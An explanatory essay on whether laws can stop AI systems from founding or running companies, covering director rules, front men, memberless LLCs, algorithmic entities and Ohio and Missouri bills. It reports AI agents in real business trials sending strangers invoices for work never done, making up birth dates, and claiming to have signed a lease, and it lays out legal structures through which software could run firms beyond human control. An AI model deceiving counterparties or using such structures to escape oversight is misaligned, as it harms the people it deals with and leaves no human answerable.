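# Can laws stop AI from founding or running companies? Front men, unregistered businesses and the enforcement of human control

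## Which humans the law requires behind a company

The law treats a company as a person, called a legal person to distinguish it from a natural person, meaning a human being. A company can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, and it continues to exist when the people behind it change. Company law determines who may create a company, who may run it and who is liable when it does harm. Most of those rules date from a time when only humans could run a company. AI systems can now do much of that work, and several governments are writing rules on whether an AI system may own, direct or manage a company. Critics reply that such rules are easy to evade, because a human front man can sign for decisions an AI makes, or the business can trade without registering as a company. Whether the critics are right depends first on what the law already requires, which varies by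 country and type of firm.

### Owners, directors, officers and managers

Naive, a vendor whose software lets AI agents set up US firms, lists the practical reasons people form companies in its sales material: a legal entity holds the bank account, owns the web domain, signs the contracts and absorbs the liability. Liability matters most here. A company's owners normally have limited liability, so they can lose the money they put in but not their houses. If a bakery company owes $200,000 and has $50,000, its creditors share the $50,000 and can't take the owners' savings unless there was fraud or a personal guarantee. People who personally commit a wrong are still liable for it, but company law partly separated running a business from paying for its mistakes long before anyone thought of an AI running one.

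The founder creates the company by filing papers, which require little detail. In Delaware, where a large share of big US companies register, the Delaware Code lets a founder describe the business as "any lawful act or activity". The owners hold shares and elect the directors, who form a board. The board, not the owners, has the power to run the company. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the business runs "by or under the direction of" the directors. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law. Directors are also fiduciaries, meaning people who hold power for someone else's benefit, according to Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials.

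The board usually appoints officers, such as a chief executive or a treasurer, who do the daily work. Corporations use the word "manager" loosely, but it is a technical term in a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US form that runs mostly on a private operating agreement among its owners, called members. An LLC's manager is whoever the agreement puts in charge. One human can fill all these roles. Delaware law allows a board of one director and lets the same person hold any number of offices.

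### Where the statutes require a human

Writers on AI directors most often cite section 141(b) of the Delaware Code, which says a board has one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". According to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, California and Nevada have the same requirement, and Nevada also sets a minimum age of 18. As that title suggests, the usual question was whether one company could sit on the board of another, and the drafters were not thinking of software.

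Britain's rules were looser for a long time, with no restriction before 2006 on companies serving as directors (Oxford Law Blogs, 2017). Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* then required every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. The official notes to the Act explain that a company may still be a director, but not the only one. They add that the holder of the office of Archbishop of Canterbury counts as a natural person for this purpose. If a company has no human director, a minister can order it to appoint one within a period of one to three months. If the company ignores the order, it and every officer at fault commit an offence punishable by a fine. The company complies with the order by making the appointment and notifying the registrar, whatever the new director does or fails to do afterwards.

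Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015. Section 156A of the *Companies Act 2006* would require every director to be a natural person, void any other appointment and punish the company that made it. As of August 2026 ministers had brought it into force only for specified purposes, so a company still needs only one human director. The section preserves the liability of anyone who, without a valid appointment, purports to act as a director or acts as a shadow director, a person whose instructions the board usually follows. But the section refers throughout to a "person", and an AI system is currently neither a natural nor a legal one.

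India has a similar rule to Delaware's, requiring the board to consist "only of individuals". Jain, in *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, gives the fullest reason for such a rule. Jain argues that good faith requires actual honesty, and that independent judgment requires someone who deliberates for themselves. Indian courts also convict a company by attributing to it the guilty mind of the humans who direct it. On Jain's account, a software director would have no mind to attribute, so appointing one would leave a gap in accountability. By contrast, Daeenabi argues in a note for the *Hastings Law Journal* that US corporations should have the option of appointing AI directors alongside human ones.

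The law is less strict about officers than about directors. Section 142 of the Delaware Code, which covers officers, does not require them to be natural persons, but Nevada law does. California's code does not say whether officers must be human. *Is There A President AI In Your Corporation's Future?* (Bishop, 2023) concludes that a "President AI" may be possible there, because the code provides that "person" *includes* a corporation as well as a natural person, and courts usually read "includes" as widening a definition. The argument is weak and a court could easily reject it, but the code does not expressly bar an AI officer.

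The largest gap in the requirement for human managers is in firms that are not corporations. Rhee (2025) writes in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that US law requires corporate managers to be natural persons but allows legal persons to manage non-corporate firms. The first part is too broad for officers, given Delaware's wording. An LLC can therefore be managed by a second LLC, which can be managed by a third. An AI system cannot be the named manager because it is not a legal person, but the rule Rhee describes does not require the manager to be human. There are normally humans further along the chain as owners, although some legal scholars argue that an LLC could end up with no members, as its owners are called.

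### Holding the office and making the decisions

All of these rules concern who may hold an office, but Delaware's statute leaves office holders plenty of room to let someone or something else make the decisions. The board need not manage the business itself, because management "under the direction of" the board is enough. Directors can act without a meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically. They are fully protected when they rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on an outside expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. Section 141(a) also lets the company's founding certificate give the board's powers to some other "person or persons", and it does not require them to be human.

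An AI agent could pick a supplier, negotiate the price, draft the board resolution and email it to the company's only director, who replies "I consent". The board has then acted, and it has complied with the letter of section 141(b), which forbids only non-human directors. If the purpose of such a rule is that humans should decide, whether the board met it depends on what the director did before replying. A director who read the contract and compared it with two other bids made a decision, but one who replies "I consent" to forty such emails a day probably did not, and the company's files could look identical in both cases. A director who pays no attention at all may be in breach of fiduciary duty, but a court will look into it only if somebody sues.

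Kelley (2026) wants AI systems to sit on boards with full voting power, and *Codifying Command* describes ways to achieve part of this under present law. A director could grant a power of attorney, which lets another act in the director's name. The AI could operate through a company formed for the purpose, which Kelley calls a "wrapper". Or the company could amend its bylaws to delegate decisions to the system. Courts may well resist some of these methods, especially the power of attorney, because directors generally cannot vote by proxy. Still, both supporters of AI directors and critics of weak rules can conclude from these methods that the natural-person requirement controls who holds a board seat much more firmly than who makes the decisions.

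An AI can have real influence over a company without validly holding any office. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture fund announced that it had given a program named VITAL a seat on its board, and its managing partner said the firm would make no investment without VITAL's approval. That promise amounted to a veto, whatever the seat's legal status. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company later made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting board observer. Jain cites both cases. A rule about who may be a director would not cover the observer, and it would cover the veto only if it also governed how the human directors make decisions.

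### How much of a business AI now runs

An AI agent can already largely set up a company. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) announced in May that an agent using the financial service Meow could form an LLC and open its bank account in a single conversation, and that customers could have a separate LLC for each agent. These are a seller's claims about its own product. Naive describes a similar service in which the agent runs the process, but an identity check comes before the filing.

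The best-documented attempts to have AI run the business afterwards come from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real shops. At its San Francisco store, Andon Market, the company gave an agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude models, a $100,000 budget and a credit card, and told it to turn a profit. Luna recruited two full-time workers. *On Running a Real Business*, posted under Luna's name on the store's thirteenth day, lists a book club and consignment deals with local artists. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, described the company's shops and cafés as having no human "decision-makers".

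That description somewhat overstates the AI's role. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. The founders signed the three-year lease, and the company's staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Luna claimed to have signed the lease itself, though the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. In August 2026 the store dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had issued the warnings and recommended the dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. So the AI makes most of the decisions, and a human or a company acts wherever a contract needs a party who can be held to it.

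The commercial results have been poor so far. By September the San Francisco store had few customers and was losing money fast, according to an SFGATE report relayed by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In Stockholm, an agent built on Google's Gemini secured permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. The café took in $5,700 in about its first month and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026).

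In December 2026, Andon Labs ran a more systematic trial in which three leading models each started five online businesses. They had $1,000 per business, a bank account and a debit card, and were not allowed human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports 12 sales, $825.91 in revenue and a combined loss of $2,742, before the cost of computing. All 15 businesses lost money, from $18 for the most cautious to $503 for a printer of funeral programmes, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. The models look far better in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' simulated year of running vending machines, with an average balance of about $15,500, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales in the real trial.

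The businesses ran for only three days, and models improve quickly, so these losses are weak evidence about next year. The trial is more useful for showing where the agents ran into the law's assumption that a human is present. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help. Claude Fable 5.2 would not enter a false birth date on a sign-up form. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the most independent of the three, twice made up a birth date.

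### Three meanings of "effective"

People who ask whether a restriction on AI-run companies would work can have any of three results in mind, and a rule may achieve one without the others.

One test, the office test, is that no AI system is a director, officer, manager or owner of the company. It is the easiest to apply, because much of the evidence is in registers and company papers. Existing law already imposes most of this requirement for directors. Andon Market would pass, since the lease and the employment contracts bind Andon Labs and not Luna.

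The answerability test is whether some human answers for harm, by paying damages, losing the right to run companies or going to prison. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes another trial, in which seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for work it had never done. The invoices in the trial came to $12,431, and the laboratory voided them at once. If an LLC with $300 in the bank had sent them, anyone who paid would have had a claim against the LLC for whatever was left. Recovering more, or bringing a fraud charge, would have required a human who was personally at fault, and an owner named in the company's papers might not be if they knew nothing about the invoices.

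The decision test is whether humans really decide. Luna's recommendation to dismiss the late worker passes if the reviewers looked at the record and could have refused, but not if they would have signed anything Luna sent. The paperwork is the same either way, so an investigator would need to know what the reviewers saw, how long they spent on it and how often they had refused before. A company can satisfy the other two tests and still fail this one, for example if a wealthy sole director accepts full personal liability but approves whatever the AI proposes. That arrangement should be fairly satisfactory to someone worried about unpaid victims, but it does almost nothing for someone worried that humans will lose control of the economy.

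## The case that restrictions will be evaded

Sceptics usually grant that a government can keep AI systems off the register of directors, but they doubt that this would keep humans in charge. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the broadest version of this argument in 2026. He thinks that even if every country banned AI from founding and running companies, and could enforce the letter of the ban, it would fail in spirit because people could get round it with almost no effort. A company could let AI systems make every decision while a human front man signs the papers. Or an AI could control a business that works like a company but never incorporates, so a law about companies would not cover it.

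### The profit in copying a manager

Byrnes spends only a few sentences on the law. Most of his case is about why people would want to get round it, and it concerns AI well beyond large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and agents. He expects the best humans will always be better than language models at founding and running companies. But human brains do this work, so he sees no physical reason why a machine could not, and a machine could do far more of it. Fast enough software could fit the equivalent of 240 hours of studying the business into a chief executive's 24-hour day. Andon Labs' agents run on language models, so their losses in December 2026 are poor evidence against him. If language models do become good enough, his argument applies sooner.

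Good managers are scarce, and each can run only so many businesses. AI as good as one of them could be copied onto every chip its owner could buy, and the profits would pay for more chips. Byrnes thinks the profit incentive would put AI in charge of almost every company, even if each copy were no better than a competent human.

Byrnes argues that for AI to run companies, it takes only one person who would rather have 100,000 businesses than one. This is his answer to people who say that entrepreneurs like being in charge and would rather ask an AI for advice than hand over the business. He imagines such a person's company, "Everything, Inc.", running millions of AI systems that look for opportunities and then found, staff and manage ventures. One venture has robots making solar cells in a desert, another runs biology experiments and patents the results, and another is buying land and getting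 permits for a petrol station in Hoboken, New Jersey. They all belong to one lawful company, which spends its earnings on more chips. Byrnes admits that this is a caricature, but says the same thing could happen gradually across many firms.

Everything, Inc. is a very hard case for a ban on AIs holding office, because nobody in it has to break or bend the rule. The ventures need not be separate companies, so no AI ever founds one in the legal sense. The owner is human and the board can be too. But an owner who worked 2,000 hours a year and split the time evenly among 100,000 ventures would have 72 seconds for each. Still, a company that size is easy to see, since it holds land, patents and permits in its own name. A law about how companies make decisions, rather than who holds office in them, would therefore have an obvious target. The example is good evidence that a company can comply with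 a ban on AIs holding office while humans control very little of its business, but much weaker evidence that every other kind of rule would fail.

Byrnes also relies on the general claim that anything both technically possible and enormously profitable will happen sooner or later unless something prevents it. That seems right, but a law with serious penalties might prevent it. High profits mean that people will keep trying, but that doesn't show how many will succeed or how big a disguised business can get before someone notices. Byrnes offers no evidence from other fields where people use front men.

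He is attacking the assumption that humans will stay in charge by default. He argues that if very capable AI arrives and humans survive it, rules about who may run a company won't keep humans running them. He isn't predicting an economy of AI-run companies. He thinks it more likely that the world will permanently ban AI research before AI can run companies, and even more likely that AI will kill or disempower humanity and have no use for companies in their present form.

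### Directors who stay in post and defer

A rule can also lose its effect without anyone trying to evade it. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Looking back from 2041* is an imaginary history of how companies became automated. In the late 2020s workers consult AI more and more, and managers rearrange the work to suit it. Humans check the automated work closely at first, but later automate most of the checking. The first companies with no human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Over the following years many firms lose their human managers but keep a human board. Many firms that were slow to automate can't compete on price and close.

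By 2041 all but two small countries still require human directors, and several require human officers too. These directors and officers were properly appointed and are not fronts for anyone, but they have AI systems do much or all of their work. AI proposes the business case for most new companies and builds their core systems. Companies with no human control even in theory remain a tiny fraction of the total.

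In *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, the Swiss legal scholar Burri (2016) had briefly warned of the same danger. Autonomous systems might be so useful that managers and board members would become complacent and leave the systems in charge in practice. Burri added that company law contains little or nothing about the systems or the programmers who shape them.

Cotton-Barratt calls the history an exploration, not a prediction, so it can show only that such a path is coherent. Experiments on how carefully people check automated work are better evidence of whether directors would behave like this. The story also presents a less pessimistic picture of law than Byrnes does. After a run of scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make suppliers of management software liable when their services help a client break the law, and the main suppliers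 stop allowing such uses. A grey market of small suppliers then serves clients who want a less scrupulous service, and some of these suppliers go bankrupt when a client is caught. The liability rule therefore changes what the big suppliers do, although the rule about who sits on the board has very little effect.

### A company with no members

Byrnes's front man and Cotton-Barratt's directors are human, but Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued for years that a US company can do without humans. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he noted that Bitcoin lets software hold money without a bank and suggested that an LLC with no members would be a useful legal form for such software. One of his examples was a network of vending machines whose software pays people to install and restock them.

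Software already routinely makes decisions that bind companies. *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of ‘Autonomous Organizations’* (2021) gives the example of Bayern's colleague, whose pay rise came out of a bulk computer process. Possibly no human knew the new figure, but the employer still owed it. An LLC's operating agreement can go much further and provide that the company will do whatever a certain program decides. Members can normally amend the agreement and take away the program's power, so Bayern's solution is to remove the members.

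Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which an autonomous system determines what the company does.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machinery the system runs on and any rights in the software.
4. The founder withdraws.

The company that remains can own property, make contracts and sue, and it has no member who could overrule the program. The program need not be intelligent; it could be an automated broker of cloud storage. The company must still obey the law, and the state can take steps to dissolve it.

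LLC statutes that dissolve a company after its last member leaves may not stop a founder from setting up a company that runs without members. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, which dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) that this is a default rule, which the company's own agreement can change. New York's statute explicitly allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", so a founder could apparently specify 500 years. Even a dissolved company continues to exist while its assets are sold and its debts settled, which can take years, and people who are not members can run that process.

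Scherer, who wrote *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), is Bayern's main critic. By Bayern's account, Scherer argues that an LLC without members stops being an LLC, because New York's statute defines one as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that this definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for periods with no members. Virginia lets founders create an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for adding a member.

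Bayern's reading seems to fit the wording of the statutes better. But legislatures wrote these provisions for companies between owners, or for "shelf" companies that lawyers register in advance and sell later, and a judge could refuse to let a company rely on them permanently. Burri, who has written on the subject with Bayern, raises the same doubt. Bayern accepts that a shelf company is different from one that software is actively running.

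### Two companies that own each other

In a footnote to *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), Bayern offers another construction for courts that insist that an LLC have members. The founder registers two LLCs, A and B, with identical operating agreements that put the same system in control. A becomes a member of B, B becomes a member of A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company then has one member, and no human is a member of either.

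It is harder to make this work with two corporations that own each other. Delaware, for example, does not let a majority-owned subsidiary vote its parent's shares. LLC statutes generally have no such rule, and neither LLC would need to vote anyway, because the operating agreements already leave every decision to the software. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), UCLA law professor Lynn LoPucki says he thinks the memberless LLC is questionable, but concludes that two LLCs owning each other would probably work under all or nearly all US LLC statutes.

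Bayern also describes a version that keeps human members but takes away their power. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members of an LLC. The operating agreement puts software in charge and requires 990 members to approve any change. The founder then pays 20 of them to promise always to vote no. That leaves at most 980 yes votes, too few to overrule the software. A law requiring LLCs to have human members would not prevent this arrangement.

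Bayern considers this more secure than leaving one friendly human in place, because a sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the company's money. Byrnes's front man poses the same problem when no human is behind the AI, because he has the legal power to betray it. If a wealthy human owns the business and merely lets AI run it, the problem mostly disappears, since the owner can sue or replace the front man.

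### Whether a court would stop it

Scherer's broader objection, as Bayern summarises it, is that judges would refuse to recognise a company run by nobody, whatever the statute appears to allow, because they would find it absurd. Bayern's best reply is to ask how the question would reach a judge. He imagines a robot that controls an LLC and has it buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company that owns it. Operating agreements are private, so the seller had no reason to ask about this one. The neighbours dislike living next to a robot, but they have suffered no legal wrong. If a court declared the company dissolved, it would have to decide whether the seller gets the house back and also keeps the $350,000.

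The example suits the argument because nobody in it has lost anything. If the LLC had sold a house with a concealed fault, or invoiced strangers for work never done, as one of Bottleneck Labs' agents did, there would be plaintiffs with a strong reason to find out who controlled it. Bayern sets aside the question of whether such companies would make fraud too hard to police, given that fraud requires human intent.

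He adds that organisers could simply lie, by naming a false member or by rewriting the operating agreement when a lawsuit threatens. Some surely could, but that is a prediction about how often people get away with lying and has no bearing on whether the structure is lawful. His legal argument rests on statutory text and on the history of business forms that lawyers once thought strange, such as the company with a single owner. He cites no judgment upholding an LLC of this kind. He also accepts that legislatures could repeal the provisions he relies on, so his structures are much better evidence about the gaps in existing US law than about how a new restriction would fare.

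### Doubts under other countries' law

The constructions work less well outside the United States. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) explains that a GmbH, the usual German private company, can lose its only member, for instance if the member dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. German scholars have disagreed about the result since 1915. Some think a memberless company is legally impossible and others think it could last indefinitely, but the prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. Häusermann, in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, writes that Swiss law does not permit memberless companies and requires every private legal entity to have a governing body that includes at least one human. A Swiss non-profit foundation could probably own an autonomous system, but it would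 still need human trustees. Britain requires a human director and, as LoPucki notes, does not let a subsidiary become a member of its own parent company, which rules out a simple pair of companies that own each other.

Bayern answers that one permissive US state would be enough. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the place of registration to a company's internal arrangements, so a company valid in one state is normally valid in the others. Burri is less sure that this would hold abroad. Countries recognise each other's types of company partly because they know what people use them for, and Burri expects an LLC housing an AI to attract legal challenges.

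Some state legislatures have moved towards Bayern's position. Vermont created a kind of LLC that can hand some or all of its decisions to blockchain software, and Bayern regards this statute and a similar one in Wyoming as almost a safe harbour for his techniques. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code.

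It is less clear how many people would want a company that belongs to nobody, since a founder who withdraws gives up the profits as well as the control. Häusermann suggests there may be more demand for AI-run companies with human owners, who will want a say in them. If so, the commercial pressure Byrnes describes would lead mostly to companies like Everything, Inc., and people would use Bayern's constructions mainly for other purposes.

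### LoPucki's case that governments could not police it

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a company in which software makes the decisions without human participation and the creator can no longer modify that software. He suggests someone might launch one to finance terrorism, to carry out a dead person's wishes, to avoid liability or out of curiosity. He expects such companies to do best in crime, since nobody can imprison them. Bayern saw few systematic downsides in allowing them and favoured experimenting with them. LoPucki thinks humans should not allow them at all, and he makes four claims about why governments would struggle to stop them.

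LoPucki first argues that software can lawfully have sole control of most types of company in most countries. He tested this on Delaware corporations, which Bayern had thought unsuitable because their directors must be human. LoPucki registered BA 230 Corporation with a founding certificate under which BA 230 LLC would manage it in place of a board. Delaware issued the charter and later accepted an annual tax report that named no director. In August 2017 the state's website still listed the corporation as in good standing. The test is solid evidence of what the registry checked, but LoPucki filed the papers himself, and no court has had to decide whether the arrangement is valid.

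LoPucki also surveyed company law in eight places outside the United States, including China, Germany, India, Japan and the Cayman Islands. All required a company to have owners but let other companies be the owners. Five required the owners to appoint a human to act for the company. Except in China and Switzerland, he read these rules as a way to make somebody answerable rather than to have somebody exercise judgement.

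Where the law requires a human director, LoPucki thinks an AI could hire one. Firms in offshore centres supply nominee directors on a large scale. One standard contract requires the nominee to act only on the owner's written instructions and to resign within seven days of a request, and he cites a report of two people who each held more than 4,000 directorships. These examples show that obedient directors are easy to hire. They are weaker evidence that the arrangement would work "lawfully", because LoPucki acknowledges that almost every country requires directors to act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, whoever appointed them.

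LoPucki also claims that a company can escape a hostile law by moving its registration. It can sell its assets to a new company elsewhere, merge with a foreign company or convert into one, all without moving its offices or machines. In about 2017, six of the eight places allowed companies to enter and leave by at least one of these methods, and only China and Japan allowed none. But LoPucki points out that a government can still seize any assets that remain in its territory and set conditions for doing business there. If a company with a warehouse in Ohio re-registered in the Cayman Islands, a different company law would govern it, but Ohio could still seize the warehouse.

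LoPucki argues that governments will not close these gaps, because they compete to sell registrations and the buyers prefer fewer rules. He thinks preventing algorithmic entities would take direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, disclosure of the humans who ultimately own or control each company, and automatic cooperation between countries in tracing money. He considers these changes difficult or impossible to make in time. This political forecast has a mixed record so far. LoPucki gave a bill on ownership disclosure little hope, citing an estimate that put an earlier version's chances at 1 per cent. Congress did pass an ownership disclosure law, the Corporate Transparency Act, at the start of 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

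Finally, LoPucki claims that governments, above all in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register. When he wrote, someone could form a Delaware corporation without telling anyone who stood behind it. Private agents who set up companies for clients were often no stricter. In an experiment he cites, J.C. Sharman and colleagues found that almost half of the agents they approached did not ask for proper identification. A regulator looking for AI-run companies would therefore have had very little information about who controlled them.

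Requiring disclosure would change this somewhat. An AI-run company would have to admit what it was or name a false human controller, and investigators could then ask whether that person was plausibly in control. LoPucki reports that in ordinary criminal cases front men usually confess when the police confront them. This counts against the sceptical case, though it helps only once the police have a reason to investigate. LoPucki's reply to Bayern also counts against it. Bayern holds that software with one willing human collaborator can already do almost everything a memberless company could. LoPucki answers that a human in control of a company can go to prison, feels pressure from friends and relatives, and will usually stop short of complete ruthlessness. A front man who only follows instructions can prevent less than a real controller can, but he can still refuse to sign, and the police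 can still arrest him.

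## The case for barring AI from company office and ownership

Many US state legislators also want a human whom victims can sue and the police can arrest. Several have proposed barring AI systems from holding company office or owning property. Their main practical worry is that companies will blame software for the harm they do. Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican behind Ohio's bill, wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to the Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, supports the bill because without it a company could let an AI system cause harm and then disown its "AI agent". *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat,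 announced a bill in September 2026 to prevent the use of AI as a shield from criminal liability.

The sponsors have other motives too. Claggett appeals to the doctrine of *imago dei*, that humans bear God's image. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey by opponents of the bills, the earliest bans had little to do with AI and were mostly a reaction to campaigns to make rivers and other natural objects legal persons. These mixed motives help explain why the newer bills cover marriage and consciousness as well as company office. On company law, though, the sponsors mainly promise that some human will answer for harm, and only a few talk about who makes the decisions.

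### Ohio House Bill 469

Claggett introduced the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* in September 2025. It defines AI broadly, as any software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" such as problem solving, even if it only follows fixed rules. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, pointed out that this would include spellcheckers and satellite navigation. Claggett said he would tighten the definition.

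Section 1357.02 declares AI systems "nonsentient" and denies them "any form of legal personhood", and section 1357.03 bars them from marrying. Neither changes much today, since no US state treats an AI system as a person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that such a ban mainly constrains judges, who can develop the law case by case and might otherwise recognise AI personhood one day.

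Under section 1357.04, an AI system may not "be designated, appointed, or serve as any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a corporation, partnership or other legal entity. Any such appointment is void, so an Ohio company that named an AI as its treasurer would have no treasurer. The ban is wider than the usual rule that directors must be natural persons, because it also covers officers and the managers of LLCs. Unlike the stricter British rule of 2015, the bill sets no penalty for breaking it.

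Under section 1357.05, the law may not recognise an AI system as able to own, control or hold title to any property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Whatever an AI generates or manages belongs to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". Those could be three different persons, and the bill doesn't rank them. If Andon Labs ran its AI-managed shop in Ohio, then on a literal reading the takings could belong to Anthropic, which developed the model, though a court would almost certainly award them to Andon Labs. More importantly, "person" in the bill includes companies, so the owner of the assets need not be a human.

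Under the next three sections, humans and companies can be liable for harm, but the AI itself cannot. "The owner or user who directed or employed the AI" is responsible for harm, even if someone misused it. Developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects, but not for another person's misuse unless the claimant proves negligence or a design defect. Owners must keep "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI system that could foreseeably affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so may count as negligence.

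The bill loosely defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" an AI system. This includes developers, who might then have to answer for misuse that the bill elsewhere excuses. A court could avoid this by holding that only owners who "directed or employed" the AI are responsible. Claggett clearly intended something like that, since he said he would not blame companies for "somebody misusing their software".

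Section 1357.11 concerns companies that exist to absorb liability. Courts can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", which means making the people or companies behind a company pay its debts. The bill would allow this against a parent company, controlling entity or key stakeholder if the claimant proved any of three things:

- Someone intentionally gave the company too little money, so as to escape paying damages.
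- Someone used the corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm an AI caused.
- The parent, controlling entity or stakeholder directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to hide behind layers of companies.

In *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research staff, Strohacker (2025) reads these as the only circumstances in which such people would be liable. On that reading, the bill protects the people behind the company until the victim proves one of the three, which is an odd default for a bill against liability shields.

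### The Missouri bills

In 2026, the Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 859*, sponsored by Mike Moon, and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* proposed the same ban on AI holding company office as Ohio's bill, and almost the same rules on property and liability. Both are somewhat better for victims. They let courts pierce the corporate veil in the same three situations without ruling out others, and they void any attempt to "shift blame solely onto an AI system".

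A third Missouri bill, Joe Nicola's SB 1012, made the most serious attempt to deal with an AI that makes decisions without holding a title. The *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* added a ban on authorising an AI system "to exercise final decision-making authority over matters requiring fiduciary judgment". Its examples were corporate governance, approval of material transactions, compliance decisions and financial reporting. It also required owners and operators to document their oversight.

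By May the bill no longer contained the wording about final decisions. It barred an AI only from being chief executive, director, owner or in a similar position "for which final authority resides", according to the Missouri Committee on Legislative Research's *Fiscal Note* (2026). The Senate had also added that nothing in the section would create or expand civil liability. This greatly weakened the liability rules, because a victim would have had to rely on a claim that already existed.

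Industry groups fought the liability rules much harder than the ban on office. In its testimony, *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026), the trade association NetChoice attacked "unlimited" damages, the treatment of AI as a product and the rules for companion chatbots, but did not mention company office. TechNet, which represents several leading AI firms, called the liability provisions in Ohio's bill "an existential risk" for developers. A company gives up very little by agreeing not to appoint software as its treasurer, whereas strict liability for whatever the software does could be expensive. But the liability rules are the part of these bills most likely to affect a business with a front man, so a compromise that drops them and keeps the ban on office would mostly help evaders.

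### The four bans already enacted

AI Frontiers counts bills of this kind in 12 states since 2022 and four that have become law:

- **Idaho (2022):** AI, along with animals, objects and "environmental elements", "shall not be granted personhood", in the text that Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation* reproduces.
- **North Dakota (2023):** the state banned legal personhood for AI in April of that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023).
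- **Utah (2024):** a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI and a list of other things.
- **Tennessee (2026):** the word "person" in the state's code does not include AI, an algorithm, software or "any type of machine", as FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, records.

None of these laws settles whether something that is not a person can run a company. Tennessee's probably matters most for company law, because it changes the definition of "person", a word used throughout the code. Bishop's argument that California might allow a "President AI" depends on an open-ended definition of that word, and would be much harder to make under a definition like Tennessee's. But the Tennessee law does less than its publicity suggested. Its sponsors cited companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives in Tennessee House Republicans'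 *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), yet the law contains no rule about chief executives.

These measures leave companies as legal persons. The Tennessee sponsors stressed this, and Idaho's statute expressly preserves the status of corporations the state already recognised. An AI in Idaho can therefore still make every decision for a company that owns property, even though it cannot own property itself.

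### Pending bills and federal pressure

The fuller bills have done badly so far. Ohio's bill had three hearings in a House committee, but the Ohio House of Representatives' status page for *House Bill 469* shows no committee report. The bill will lapse when the 2025–26 session ends unless both chambers pass it first. In Missouri, SB 859 got no further than a hearing in March 2026. SB 1012 passed the Senate on 6 May, but a House committee unanimously rejected it six days later, after opponents complained of overreach and drafting errors, according to the Columbia Missourian. Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026), a guide to state AI law, reports that HB 1769 died when the session ended. Sponsors would have to reintroduce all three Missouri bills.

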